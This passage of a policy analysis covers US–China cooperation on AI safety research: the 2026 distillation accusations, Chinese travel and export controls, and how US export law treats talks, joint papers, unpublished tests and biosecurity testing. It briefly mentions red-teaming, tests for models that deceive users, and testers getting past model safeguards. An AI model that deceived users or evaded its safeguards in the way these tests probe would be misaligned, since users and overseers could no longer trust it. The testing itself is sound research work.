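RAND also cites the history of contact between American and Soviet experts, which made cooperation easier. The lack of such contact hindered cooperation with both Pakistan and China, even though circumstances "tended to favor sharing". That is hard to reconcile with the fear about readiness, because if that fear was sound, circumstances in Pakistan's case did not favour sharing. The fear is a reason to withhold some safety technology, whereas the lack of contact suggests that American and Chinese experts should meet more often. Both may have played a part, but RAND does not say how much each mattered.

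The comparison also has a technical limit. A lock is a separate device that does not make a bomb more powerful, whereas training from human feedback changes the model itself, making it both safer and more useful. A developer cannot adopt one effect without the other. The precedent therefore applies best to methods that work more like locks. Bucknall and colleagues mention techniques that would stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval, which a country could share if they lowered the risk for everyone and revealed nothing sensitive.

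With the locks, the American government decided what to share. A nonprofit or professor who works with a Chinese laboratory has to make a similar judgement without access to intelligence about where the results may go. This is a reason for private researchers to be careful, and for officials to tell them which subjects worry the government, since general nervousness doesn't help them decide what to share.

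### Publication and the value of a delay

Since most academic safety research is openly published, refusing to work with a Chinese colleague may keep very little from China. If an American team publishes a new testing method in a journal, researchers in Beijing can read it the same day. Even when Americans don't publish something, skilled Chinese researchers will probably find it out eventually.

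RAND accepts much of this but replies that delay has value because a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, especially if AI progress speeds up. That condition looks more relevant now than it did in January 2025. By July 2026, CTV News was describing American and Chinese models as reaching the stage at which AI systems can improve themselves. But RAND's argument applies only to knowledge that Americans keep secret, since refusing to discuss a paper that is already online doesn't create a lead.

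In an interview published by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, an advocate of international collaboration observed that major advances often come from practical know-how, which people pick up in laboratories and through informal contact. The speaker was arguing for openness, on the grounds that America benefits when foreign scientists bring such know-how with them. But the point supports caution equally well, because a Chinese researcher who spends a year in an American laboratory learns things that published papers leave out.

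Caution is therefore much less warranted for a conference talk on published work than for a long joint project that uses unpublished tests. A professor told The Wire China that people worry about even giving a talk in China, an activity at the harmless end of this range.

### The distillation dispute of 2026

American officials became more suspicious of Chinese AI companies during 2026 because of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. On 22 July Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology" to build its Kimi K3 model. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". These accusations led Bessent to threaten sanctions, which could make it illegal for Americans to work with Moonshot.

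Military use soon became part of the dispute. On 1 August, AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reported a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Reuters found that researchers at military and security-linked institutions had trained Chinese AI systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to improve China's defences.

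On 8 September, three US security agencies made the most detailed accusations in a joint advisory to American AI developers. The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies say they also got around American companies' ban on users in China by sending requests through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

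Chinese officials rejected all of this. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called distillation a neutral, common technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies, but said it was still willing to talk about AI. Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026) reports a similar response from the Foreign Ministry.

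The two governments disagree less about distillation than these statements suggest. The American agencies also call it "legitimate and useful", but object to its scale in this case and to how the companies got access. Xinhua's account of the Chinese reply does not mention the intermediaries or the shared subscriptions.

Outside experts were divided about the evidence against Moonshot. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several had called the July accusation "political" or "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because Fable 5 had also been available briefly in June, before the Commerce Department forced it offline,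 and a developer can add another model's outputs in the last stage of training.

The agencies also mistakenly list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. The mistake does not undermine the whole accusation, particularly as Reuters found evidence of the practice in Chinese documents. In November, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported on a larger Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other records, which found increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on American output. It is now hard to doubt that the practice is widespread, though it is less clear how much each company took or how much it helped.

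People who favour caution see the dispute as evidence of how Chinese partners behave. If a company breaks the terms of use it accepted as a customer, an American group has little reason to trust its promise to use a shared test only for safety. The military papers also suggest that anything useful may reach the Chinese armed forces, whatever the person who shared it intended. These are good reasons not to give the six companies unpublished tests or special access to American models.

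The agencies' claims are much weaker reasons to avoid Chinese academics or to stop discussing safety ideas. According to the agencies, the companies obtained model outputs through paid access to commercial products. They wanted skills such as coding, mathematics and legal work, and they needed billions of tokens. A joint paper on incident reporting would provide none of this. A joint test that let partners keep an American model's answers would provide a little, but a few thousand answers would be of little use to a company that can already buy millions. The agencies recommend three immediate steps for AI companies: detecting suspicious accounts, altering their models' responses to those accounts and sharing information with each other. None of these steps would require American researchers to avoid Chinese ones.

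Distillation could even strengthen the case for sharing safety methods. If Chinese companies can use it to copy many of the abilities of American models but lack the computing power for thorough safety training, capable models with poor safeguards will spread sooner, and withholding safety research would not slow their spread.

The dispute harmed official talks less than some expected. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China's technology sector, told Reuters in July that Chinese retaliation could prevent both the planned AI dialogue and the September summit, depending on how many Chinese companies Washington punished and how severely. The dialogue and the summit both went ahead. The American side was also divided. According to CTV News, the White House AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop", and accused leading American laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate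 their open-source competitors.

### Calls for tighter limits on scientific ties

Some members of Congress want restrictions that go well beyond AI. When the US and China renewed their long-standing agreement on scientific cooperation in 2024, a House select committee objected that China was benefiting too much, according to a speaker in the Quincy Institute's *Rekindling the U.S. China ST Relationship* (2024). In May 2026 several members introduced the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act. It would stop researchers from using federal money to work with blacklisted Chinese institutions or individuals, according to *Science Decoupling Hurts Human Progress* (2026), a critical article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The ban would cover co-authored papers, shared data, staff exchanges and joint supervision of students.

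A ban of this kind would treat a joint paper on incident reporting the same as a shared set of hacking tests, although their risks are very different. It would also leave AI safety nonprofits funded by private donations free to do either.

Some American strategists, including several close to Trump, go further and want a sharp or even complete break with the Chinese economy, according to *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026). McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, calls this imprudent and prefers to separate the two countries only in selected areas.

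Simon and Wagner (2025), who want scientists to agree on common guidelines, call the argument that China gains too much "gravely outdated". It depends on knowledge flowing mostly from the United States to China, but China is now a scientific leader itself. Americans who cut their ties would know less about what Chinese laboratories are doing. This reply is weaker for AI safety than for science generally, since RAND judged in early 2025 that the United States was clearly ahead in technical safety work. But Chinese researchers now publish dozens of safety papers a month, and Americans who never speak to them will find it harder to judge which Chinese systems are dangerous.

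## The view that larger obstacles lie elsewhere

Many Americans want contact with Chinese researchers, but some would struggle to get it even if Washington promised not to interfere. A leading Chinese engineer may need official permission to travel abroad, and may also work for a company that has secrets to protect or have a low opinion of American AI companies. If such obstacles would have prevented most joint work anyway, US export-control politics is only a minor cause of its absence. Nobody seems to have made this argument in full, but parts of it come from reporting on China's controls over its own technology and from analysts who have asked why talks between the two governments achieve so little.

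### Beijing's limits on travel

At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to Taipei Times (2025), which relayed the story, officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress and that the US might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips.

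The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* describes guidance from authorities in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang province, who wanted executives to visit the US or its allies only on urgent business but did not formally ban other trips. One start-up founder cancelled an American trip after receiving such instructions. People who did travel had to report in detail on whom they had met, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

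In 2026 the advice became a requirement for some people. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported on 26 May that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval before going abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Ghosh (2026), in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it. In September Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of certain executives also needed approval, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian account of that report, adds that officials planned to cover more people.

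Some of the restrictions are public. Rules on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July limit sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. On 15 September China also introduced regulations that let the commerce ministry and other agencies stop people who might endanger important technology from leaving the country. RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, a Thai account of Japanese reporting, says the regulations are aimed at technology executives and engineers, but that it was unclear how officials would enforce them.

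Engineers who must ask permission to travel and then account for every conversation have little reason to attend a safety workshop in Berkeley. Their absence is a serious loss because engineers at the leading companies know the newest Chinese models best. University scientists may have similar trouble. The South Korean news report *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) says China was already restricting university researchers' foreign travel before it turned to private companies.

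But Americans can still fly to Beijing. When the 2025 travel advice became known, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that foreigners were welcome at the country's AI conference that summer. Researchers can also write papers together without travelling. Travel limits therefore explain Chinese researchers' absence from American workshops much better than they explain a lack of joint papers.

### China's draft export controls

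China is also preparing its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the national list of those that are banned from export or require an export licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, AI agents and computing clusters.

In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a Q&A from the state broadcaster's news service, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that China would prohibit, for example, the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code. It would also require a licence to export some technology, such as that which uses AI to help find security flaws in software. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

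Ordinary use of Chinese models would continue. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover installing restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. By July, according to the same report, Chinese officials had discussed with major companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, whether to go further and limit foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones.

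The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, according to the commerce ministry's (MOFCOM's) official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The exemption resembles the American exclusion for fundamental research but appears to be narrower, because the American rule also covers research that is intended for publication but not yet published. Two scientists halfway through a joint project could therefore be protected in the US but less certain of protection in China.

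The ministry's spokesperson said that joint research using overseas resources, and work on international standards, would qualify for automatic licences, which are approved more or less on filing. In the meantime, Chinese exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list and, if it is, register before they transfer ownership or license it for use abroad. A cautious Chinese university could respond to that uncertainty much as a cautious American one does.

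Registration seems manageable for large companies. According to a state-television-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases of their models by 22 October, six days after the notice. A professor who wants to send an American colleague unpublished tools for finding software flaws may have a harder time, depending on the technical thresholds in the final list.

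These controls could become an obstacle to joint work on AI hacking, but they can't have caused the refusals that Chinese researchers described to Labenz in July, because the draft appeared three months later. The Chinese side had also proposed those projects, and the Americans had turned them down.

### Why the Geneva talks achieved little

The official meeting in Geneva in May 2024 suggests that talks can fail even when both governments have approved them. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames the failure on a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who hoped to get export controls lifted.

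Asia Society gives a different account, in which both sides lacked technical capacity. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's. The two accounts are compatible if American experts attended but had little authority. In both, the Chinese delegation was not equipped to discuss model testing in detail.

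Asia Society thinks this problem goes well beyond one meeting. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the officials who understand advanced models usually cannot make decisions about them, and those who can are unable to evaluate the models.

The American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI has more experience testing advanced models than any other part of the government, but it cannot stop a release, and companies cooperate voluntarily. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations.

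In China, several ministries, the security services and the army share responsibility, and none has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. Asia Society accepts that distrust and rivalry remain fundamental, but argues that even when leaders want to cooperate, nobody can turn their agreement into regular technical work.

This is a convincing account of the official talks, but it explains much less about private research. Two university laboratories do not need a government office with the right mandate to compare methods for detecting deception in models. The lack of such an office does make their work less valuable, because there may be no one in either government ready to adopt a good test. But it could also make unofficial experts more useful, since they have knowledge that officials lack.

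Xiao also describes a gap between expertise and authority, but argues that the main obstacles are "less technical than political" because many of the technical questions are already under discussion at IDAIS and in Track II meetings. Xiao suggests, among other things, avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, which implies that American policy is one of the larger obstacles after all.

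### Company secrets and distrust of American laboratories

Much of what a company knows about the dangers of its newest model would also interest a competitor. Singer wants the two countries to exchange good practice on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But he wants each side to withhold its methods for making models disclose sensitive data, along with specialist knowledge in fields like biology. He also wants American officials to work closely with developers to avoid giving away intellectual property by accident.

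Secrecy of this kind has little to do with export law. An American developer would be almost as unwilling to show its unreleased model to a British competitor. Chinese officials have commercial worries too. According to The Decoder, they feared in 2025 that American companies would obtain Chinese technology through acquisitions or licensing deals.

Researchers still have a lot they can work on despite secrecy. In the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview with Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, Labenz lists a public framework for managing severe risks, which Concordia wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, and a public technical report on tests of more than 20 models in seven areas of risk. Singer reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said Shanghai AI Lab's results on extreme risks were similar to his company's. Researchers can evidently make some useful comparisons without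 sharing secrets.

Distrust may be harder to overcome. Liu Shengyu works at DeepSeek on the low-level programs that make chips run models quickly. In a blog post on 13 September 2026 about life alongside superhuman AI, he wrote that he trusted neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to share the most advanced AI cheaply and openly. He compared Anthropic controlling such a system to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

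In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zhang (2026) found overwhelming support for Liu on the sites where Chinese technologists gather. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and others dismissed its chief executive Dario Amodei's warnings about AI risk as scaremongering. Zhang thinks the Chinese who know the American AI community best are starting to conclude that hostility to China is its only motive.

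This could damage safety work in particular. Anthropic is among the companies that talk most about catastrophic risk, and a Chinese engineer who sees such talk as a cover for American dominance will probably be suspicious of a safety workshop too. Zhang traces some of Amodei's outlook to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many American safety nonprofits have roots in the same movement, so distrust of Anthropic may extend to them.

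A viral post and its comments are weak evidence about a whole profession, though, especially as Liu does not work on safety. The anger also seems recent. In the 2025 interview, Tse observed that people in Chinese AI circles feared the United States less than Americans feared China. In 2026, Labenz met Chinese researchers who still wanted American partners. He reports that some of them are now reluctant, and one reason is that Americans had turned them down.

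### The contact that continues

A strong and general fear of Washington should have made visits and joint statements rare. Yet contact continued through 2025 and 2026:

| Date | People | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai | Signed a statement on keeping advanced AI aligned and under human control |
| 2026 | Scientists at the IDAIS meeting in London | Signed a declaration on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |
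| Spring 2026 | Kelly, Beall and Elmgren | Visited China to discuss people losing control of AI |
| Summer 2026 | R. David Edelman and Xiao Qian | Shared a stage at a United Nations conference in Geneva |
| Summer 2026 | Stephen Casper | Spoke at a conference in Beijing |
| October 2026 | A delegation from Concordia AI | Briefed OpenAI staff and visited New York, Washington and Berkeley |

Xiao wrote in September 2026 that the number of Track II dialogues was growing. Less formal contact also continues. Zhang described a conversation about Amodei's politics with a Chinese attendee at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer. In July, AI developers and entrepreneurs from several countries met in Hong Kong, where Pak-Sun Ting, who runs Votee AI, told the South China Morning Post that they would work together "as long as they allow us". *Bridging the divide* (Chik, 2026) presents that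 meeting as an exchange about technology and business, so the meeting is weak evidence about safety research.

This record shows that fear has not stopped most contact. It is less useful for judging whether fear has stopped joint research, because hardly anyone in the table needed to share unpublished tests or code. The people involved are also unusually well protected. A prosecutor or a congressional committee would hesitate to pursue a Turing laureate, and a famous professor can survive the loss of a grant. A junior researcher at a small nonprofit has no such protection, and newspapers don't report it when that person declines an invitation.

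Xiao reports a growing number of dialogues but fewer chances for researchers to meet directly, perhaps because senior people are meeting more often while ordinary researchers meet less.

The growth in contact also doesn't prove that nothing is holding it back. Chinese safety research has expanded rapidly since 2023, and governments now worry openly about AI-enabled attacks. Those changes alone should have increased contact, and the record cannot show how much more it would have grown if nobody had been afraid.

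### How the causes feed each other

Some of the Chinese limits are responses to American actions. The fear of detention behind the 2025 travel advice goes back to 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at Washington's request in a case about sanctions on Iran. At Geneva, the Chinese delegation was mainly interested in American export controls. Amodei's support for those controls is one source of the anger at Anthropic. Even the spokesperson who said China's draft list targeted no particular country pointed out that other major economies restrict exports too.

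Other limits on cooperation would probably exist even without US export-control politics. China has long controlled the travel of people with sensitive knowledge, including nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned companies. According to InternetUA, officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus, an AI company, for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo. Beijing's alarm in this case came from a commercial purchase rather than a threat by US officials.

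The effects of obstacles on the two sides also multiply, because a joint project needs both partners. Suppose researchers propose 100 projects in a year, fear of Washington stops half of the American partners, and Chinese restrictions stop 80% of the Chinese partners, regardless of which American they are paired with. Ten projects would go ahead. There would be 20 if the Americans lost their fear, or 50 if China lifted its restrictions instead. On these invented figures, the Chinese restrictions are by far the larger obstacle, but American fear still halves the amount of joint work. That fear would matter even more if a friendlier American policy also led Beijing to relax its restrictions.

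### Evidence that could separate the causes

A comparison with researchers in other countries would help most. British and Canadian safety groups face much the same Chinese travel rules and company secrecy as American ones, but have less to fear from the US Congress. If they do far more joint research with Chinese colleagues than American groups of similar size and interests, American politics is probably an important cause. If they do equally little, the obstacles are more likely to be Chinese restrictions or commercial secrecy. The comparison would be imperfect because some foreign groups depend on American donors or employ Americans, and may share that fear.

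The approval rules for private companies' staff date from 2026. If they are a major obstacle, joint work with engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba should have fallen more since then than joint work with university scientists, and workshops should have fallen more than online projects. A decline that began before 2026, or that affected online work just as badly, would need another explanation.

Someone both sides trust could also collect records of projects that never happened. The records would only need to show who proposed each project and when, who turned it down, and whether a lawyer, an employer or a government office had advised against it. Chinese researchers told Labenz that they had been refused without being given reasons, so the Americans who refused them would have to supply the reasons, probably in confidence.

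The US government could run the most direct test by having the Commerce Department state in writing that certain kinds of safety research need no licence. If American groups then revived projects they had shelved, that would be good evidence that uncertainty about the rules had been holding them back. If the projects resumed but the groups' Chinese partners could not get permission to take part, Beijing's limits would be the next obstacle to remove.

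## What US export law restricts and what it leaves free

Whether an American may share something with a Chinese colleague depends mostly on four criteria in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR): whether the information is public or soon will be, whether it appears on a list of sensitive technologies, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. Much AI safety work is public, and for public work the other three criteria hardly matter. They matter for material that researchers keep private, and safety researchers have unusual reasons to keep things private. Publishing a test of whether a model can help make a weapon may be dangerous, and a test whose answers are online may end up in a model's training data.

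The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and "technology", which means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A conversation about whether governments should tell each other about AI accidents contains no technology in this sense. Much Track II discussion is therefore outside the EAR.

### Published and publishable work

Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations, unclassified technology and software count as published once the public can obtain them and pass them on freely, for instance from a library, a public website or a conference that interested people can generally attend. Published material is not subject to the EAR, so an American may send it even to an organisation on the Entity List. Narrow exceptions cover some encryption software and files that let a machine produce gun parts.

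The rule also lets researchers send an unpublished manuscript to co-authors, editors or reviewers, American or foreign, if they intend the information to become public once a journal or conference accepts it. But presenting a new method to 20 invited experts at a private workshop does not count as publishing it. Many AI safety meetings are private, so unpublished results presented there need some other exemption.

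Research that US export law leaves free is usually covered by the fundamental research exclusion. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) traces the idea to a 1985 Reagan administration directive, still in force, that the results of such research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. Under the directive, the government was to classify the work if national security required control.

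The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* currently defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. If the researchers intend to publish, their findings are outside the EAR from the moment of discovery. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or review it to check that it does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets. The exclusion no longer applies if the sponsor can veto publication for other reasons.

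The exclusion covers the results of research but not all of its inputs. If a chip company lends a professor confidential design data, the data remain subject to the EAR even though the professor will publish the findings.

The exclusion also ends when researchers decide to keep something secret. For example, an American team might write 500 questions to test whether models deceive their users, publish 400, and follow good testing practice by withholding 100 so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. The 400 are free for anyone to use. The other 100, even if harmless, become subject to the EAR once the team decides to withhold them, if they count as technology or software at all.

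### When unpublished material needs a licence

Most material subject to the EAR needs no licence. BIS keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and Americans can generally send unlisted items to China without a licence unless the recipient or intended use is restricted. The 100 secret questions about deception are unlikely to be on the list. Tools for breaking into computers, methods for producing dangerous pathogens and technology for making advanced chips are more likely to be on it.

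The rules also apply inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Under the bureau's *§ 734.15 Release*, people can release technology by talking, writing or letting someone inspect an item that reveals it. Explaining a controlled technique to a Chinese student in Boston can therefore count as an export to China, though explaining an unlisted one normally needs no licence. People with US permanent residence or protected status are exempt, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports*.

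### Support for weapons and military intelligence

Americans can also break the regulations without exporting anything. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids them, wherever they are, to support certain activities without a licence, including the development of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world and military-intelligence work in China. Support includes any service they know "may assist or benefit" such work.

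The exclusions for published information and fundamental research help less here, because BIS wrote them into the part of the rule on Chinese chip factories but not the part on weapons and military intelligence. A professor who gives an ordinary talk in Beijing is still at little risk, because whether the rule applies depends on what the professor knows. Advising a laboratory that openly works for Chinese military intelligence would be riskier, even if the advice came from published papers.

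In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the rule to support for foreign military users, military production and intelligence services. The text in force in August 2026 did not include this extension.

### Penalties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each wilful violation. The maximum civil penalty per violation is about $374,000 (2025 rate) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar an offender from exporting.

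A researcher who misreads the regulations in good faith has probably not committed a crime, because a criminal violation must be wilful. But BIS can generally impose a civil penalty without proving intent, and a single maximum penalty might force a small nonprofit to close.

### The Entity List and the SDN List

The two main American blacklists work differently, and people often confuse them, as the organisers of the NeurIPS conference did in 2026.

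| | Entity List | SDN List |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | BIS, in the Commerce Department | The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), in the Treasury |
| What it restricts | Sending items covered by the EAR | Almost all dealings in money, goods and services |
| Discussing published research | Allowed | Usually allowed, if no service or payment is involved |
| Paying a visiting speaker's hotel bill | Allowed | Generally prohibited |

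Sanctions law has its own protection for the exchange of ideas. In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to regulate trade in "informational materials", such as books. Congress extended it to newer media in 1994. The same law exempts most personal communication that transfers nothing of value. The amendment does not limit the EAR, but the EAR's rule on published information gives similar protection.

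The protection is strongest for works that already exist. An American may read a sanctioned company's published paper, but writing a new one with the company's researchers could count as an exchange of services and might need a licence.

Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Signals Policy Change on Holding Conferences with Sanctioned Speakers* (2024) describes a dispute over whether sanctioned people may speak at conferences. The Foundation for Global Political Exchange, an American nonprofit, wanted five sanctioned people to speak at a 2022 event in Beirut. OFAC refused permission on the grounds that giving them an audience was a service. The foundation sued, and in November 2024 OFAC decided that no licence was necessary after all.

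OFAC relied on the facts of that event. The foundation would not pay the speakers or cover their travel and lodging, and would not act on their behalf. Nobody would give or receive specialised training. A political discussion can meet those conditions fairly easily, but a technical workshop on testing AI models might count as specialised training. Morgan Lewis advises Americans not to exchange technical information with sanctioned people at all.

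The difference between the lists would matter if Bessent carried out his threat to sanction Chinese AI companies. Americans can discuss public research with a company on the Entity List, and even jointly test its public models, but they would probably have to stop the joint testing if the Treasury added the company to the SDN List.

### Talks and joint papers

An American who gives a talk at a Chinese university about a published paper does not need an export licence, even if the university is on the Entity List. Questions afterwards are riskier, since an answer might include unpublished details of an employer's model. A laptop is also an item under the EAR, and leaving one with a listed host could require a licence. These risks are manageable, and the anxiety Ren described about such talks goes well beyond the export rules.

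A joint paper with a professor at Tsinghua is nearly as safe if both authors intend to publish everything. They can exchange drafts under the rule on manuscripts, and their findings qualify as fundamental research. The American author could also send the draft to a professor at a university on the Entity List, because material outside the EAR stays outside it even when the recipient is listed.

Suppose an American developer joins the project, gives the researchers confidential information about its model, and reserves the right to block the paper. The confidential information was never excluded from export controls, and the developer's right to block publication means the results are no longer excluded either. The American researcher would then have to check whether any of this material is controlled before sending it to Beijing.

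Funding can add limits separate from the EAR. Mayer Brown mentions a law that bars NASA from spending federal money on cooperation with China or Chinese companies. A paper can therefore comply with export rules but break the terms of a grant.

### A workshop with a listed institute

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a nonprofit research institute that develops large AI models. On 25 March 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added it to the Entity List for acquiring or trying to acquire American items in support of China's military modernisation (*Additions to the Entity List*, 2025). BIS accused BAAI and a related company of developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. Americans now need a licence to send BAAI anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

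BAAI called the decision unjustified, saying that its research was publicly accessible and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*). An institute can publish its research and still work for the military, so these points do not refute the accusation. But they help explain why The Wire China expected the listing to make international cooperation on AI risks harder.

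Under the listing, Americans may still meet BAAI's researchers, hold workshops with them, present published work and debate policy. They may even do fundamental research with them, if all of it is meant for publication and no covered material goes into the project.

The listing matters most for unpublished material that would not need a licence elsewhere. The American team with 100 secret questions could probably send them to Tsinghua without one. If the questions count as technology or software, the team would need a licence to send them to BAAI, because the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, including those too ordinary to appear on BIS's control list. The same applies to reading the questions aloud in a closed session.

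A lawyer therefore has good reason to ask what will happen at the workshop, but BAAI's listing alone is not a good reason to refuse it. The organisers could require speakers to use only public material, which would satisfy the export rules but somewhat limit the discussion. The rule on support would become a bigger worry if BIS adopted its 2024 proposal to extend it to military users, because BIS has already accused BAAI of defence work.

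Some companies are in the same position. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, now known as Z.AI, and related firms to the Entity List in January 2025. Researchers can still download and study the models Z.AI releases publicly, but they need to be much more careful about sending the company unpublished tests of those models.

### Unpublished tests and model weights

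Whether an American may share an unpublished testing tool depends largely on whether its makers plan to publish it. If they plan to release it with their paper, a Chinese co-author can generally have it early. Otherwise, they must check the control list and the recipient. A tool that scores a model's honesty will probably pass these checks, but a hacking benchmark that finds and exploits flaws in real software may not.

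Published model weights are free to share, like published software. The legal status of private weights is less clear. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the control list as part of its AI diffusion rule. The control did not cover published weights, and its threshold of 10^26 computational operations in training excluded nearly all academic models.

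The Trump administration turned against the rule, but accounts of its status differ. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says only that the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. In a discussion published by ChinaTalk in 2026, the export-control specialist Chris McGuire said the administration was not enforcing the earlier controls on models.

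The government has plainly abandoned the policy, but its announcement did not remove the rule from the regulations. A careful lawyer would still want to see the formal repeal before letting a client send a leading company's private model weights to China. Few safety researchers would want to send them. They usually have access to such models only through the developer's own servers, and the developer would refuse to share the weights for commercial reasons even if export law allowed it.

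### Joint tests of biological risk

Export law is most likely to obstruct safety work in biology, because testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can generate information that the law controls. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025), a Lawfare article on domestic testing, explains how this happens.

Biosecurity testers ask an AI model to plan a pathogen's design, write laboratory procedures or suggest ways around a technical obstacle. They record what the model gets right and how they got past its safeguards. Non-public information about producing the Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza virus or ricin can fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department's separate, stricter rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, may cover information on how to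 weaponise anthrax.

The exclusions for public information often do not cover AI safety work. A company keeps its test results confidential because they could help an attacker, so the results do not count as published. Even a model trained only on public data can combine facts in a way no public source has, which may create newly controlled information.

For testers from friendly countries, the main problem with export licensing is delay. The EAR allow exports of some biological technology without a licence to members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants coordinate controls on chemical and biological technology. Experts from other countries may need a licence that takes a month or more, while companies want to finish their tests within weeks. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

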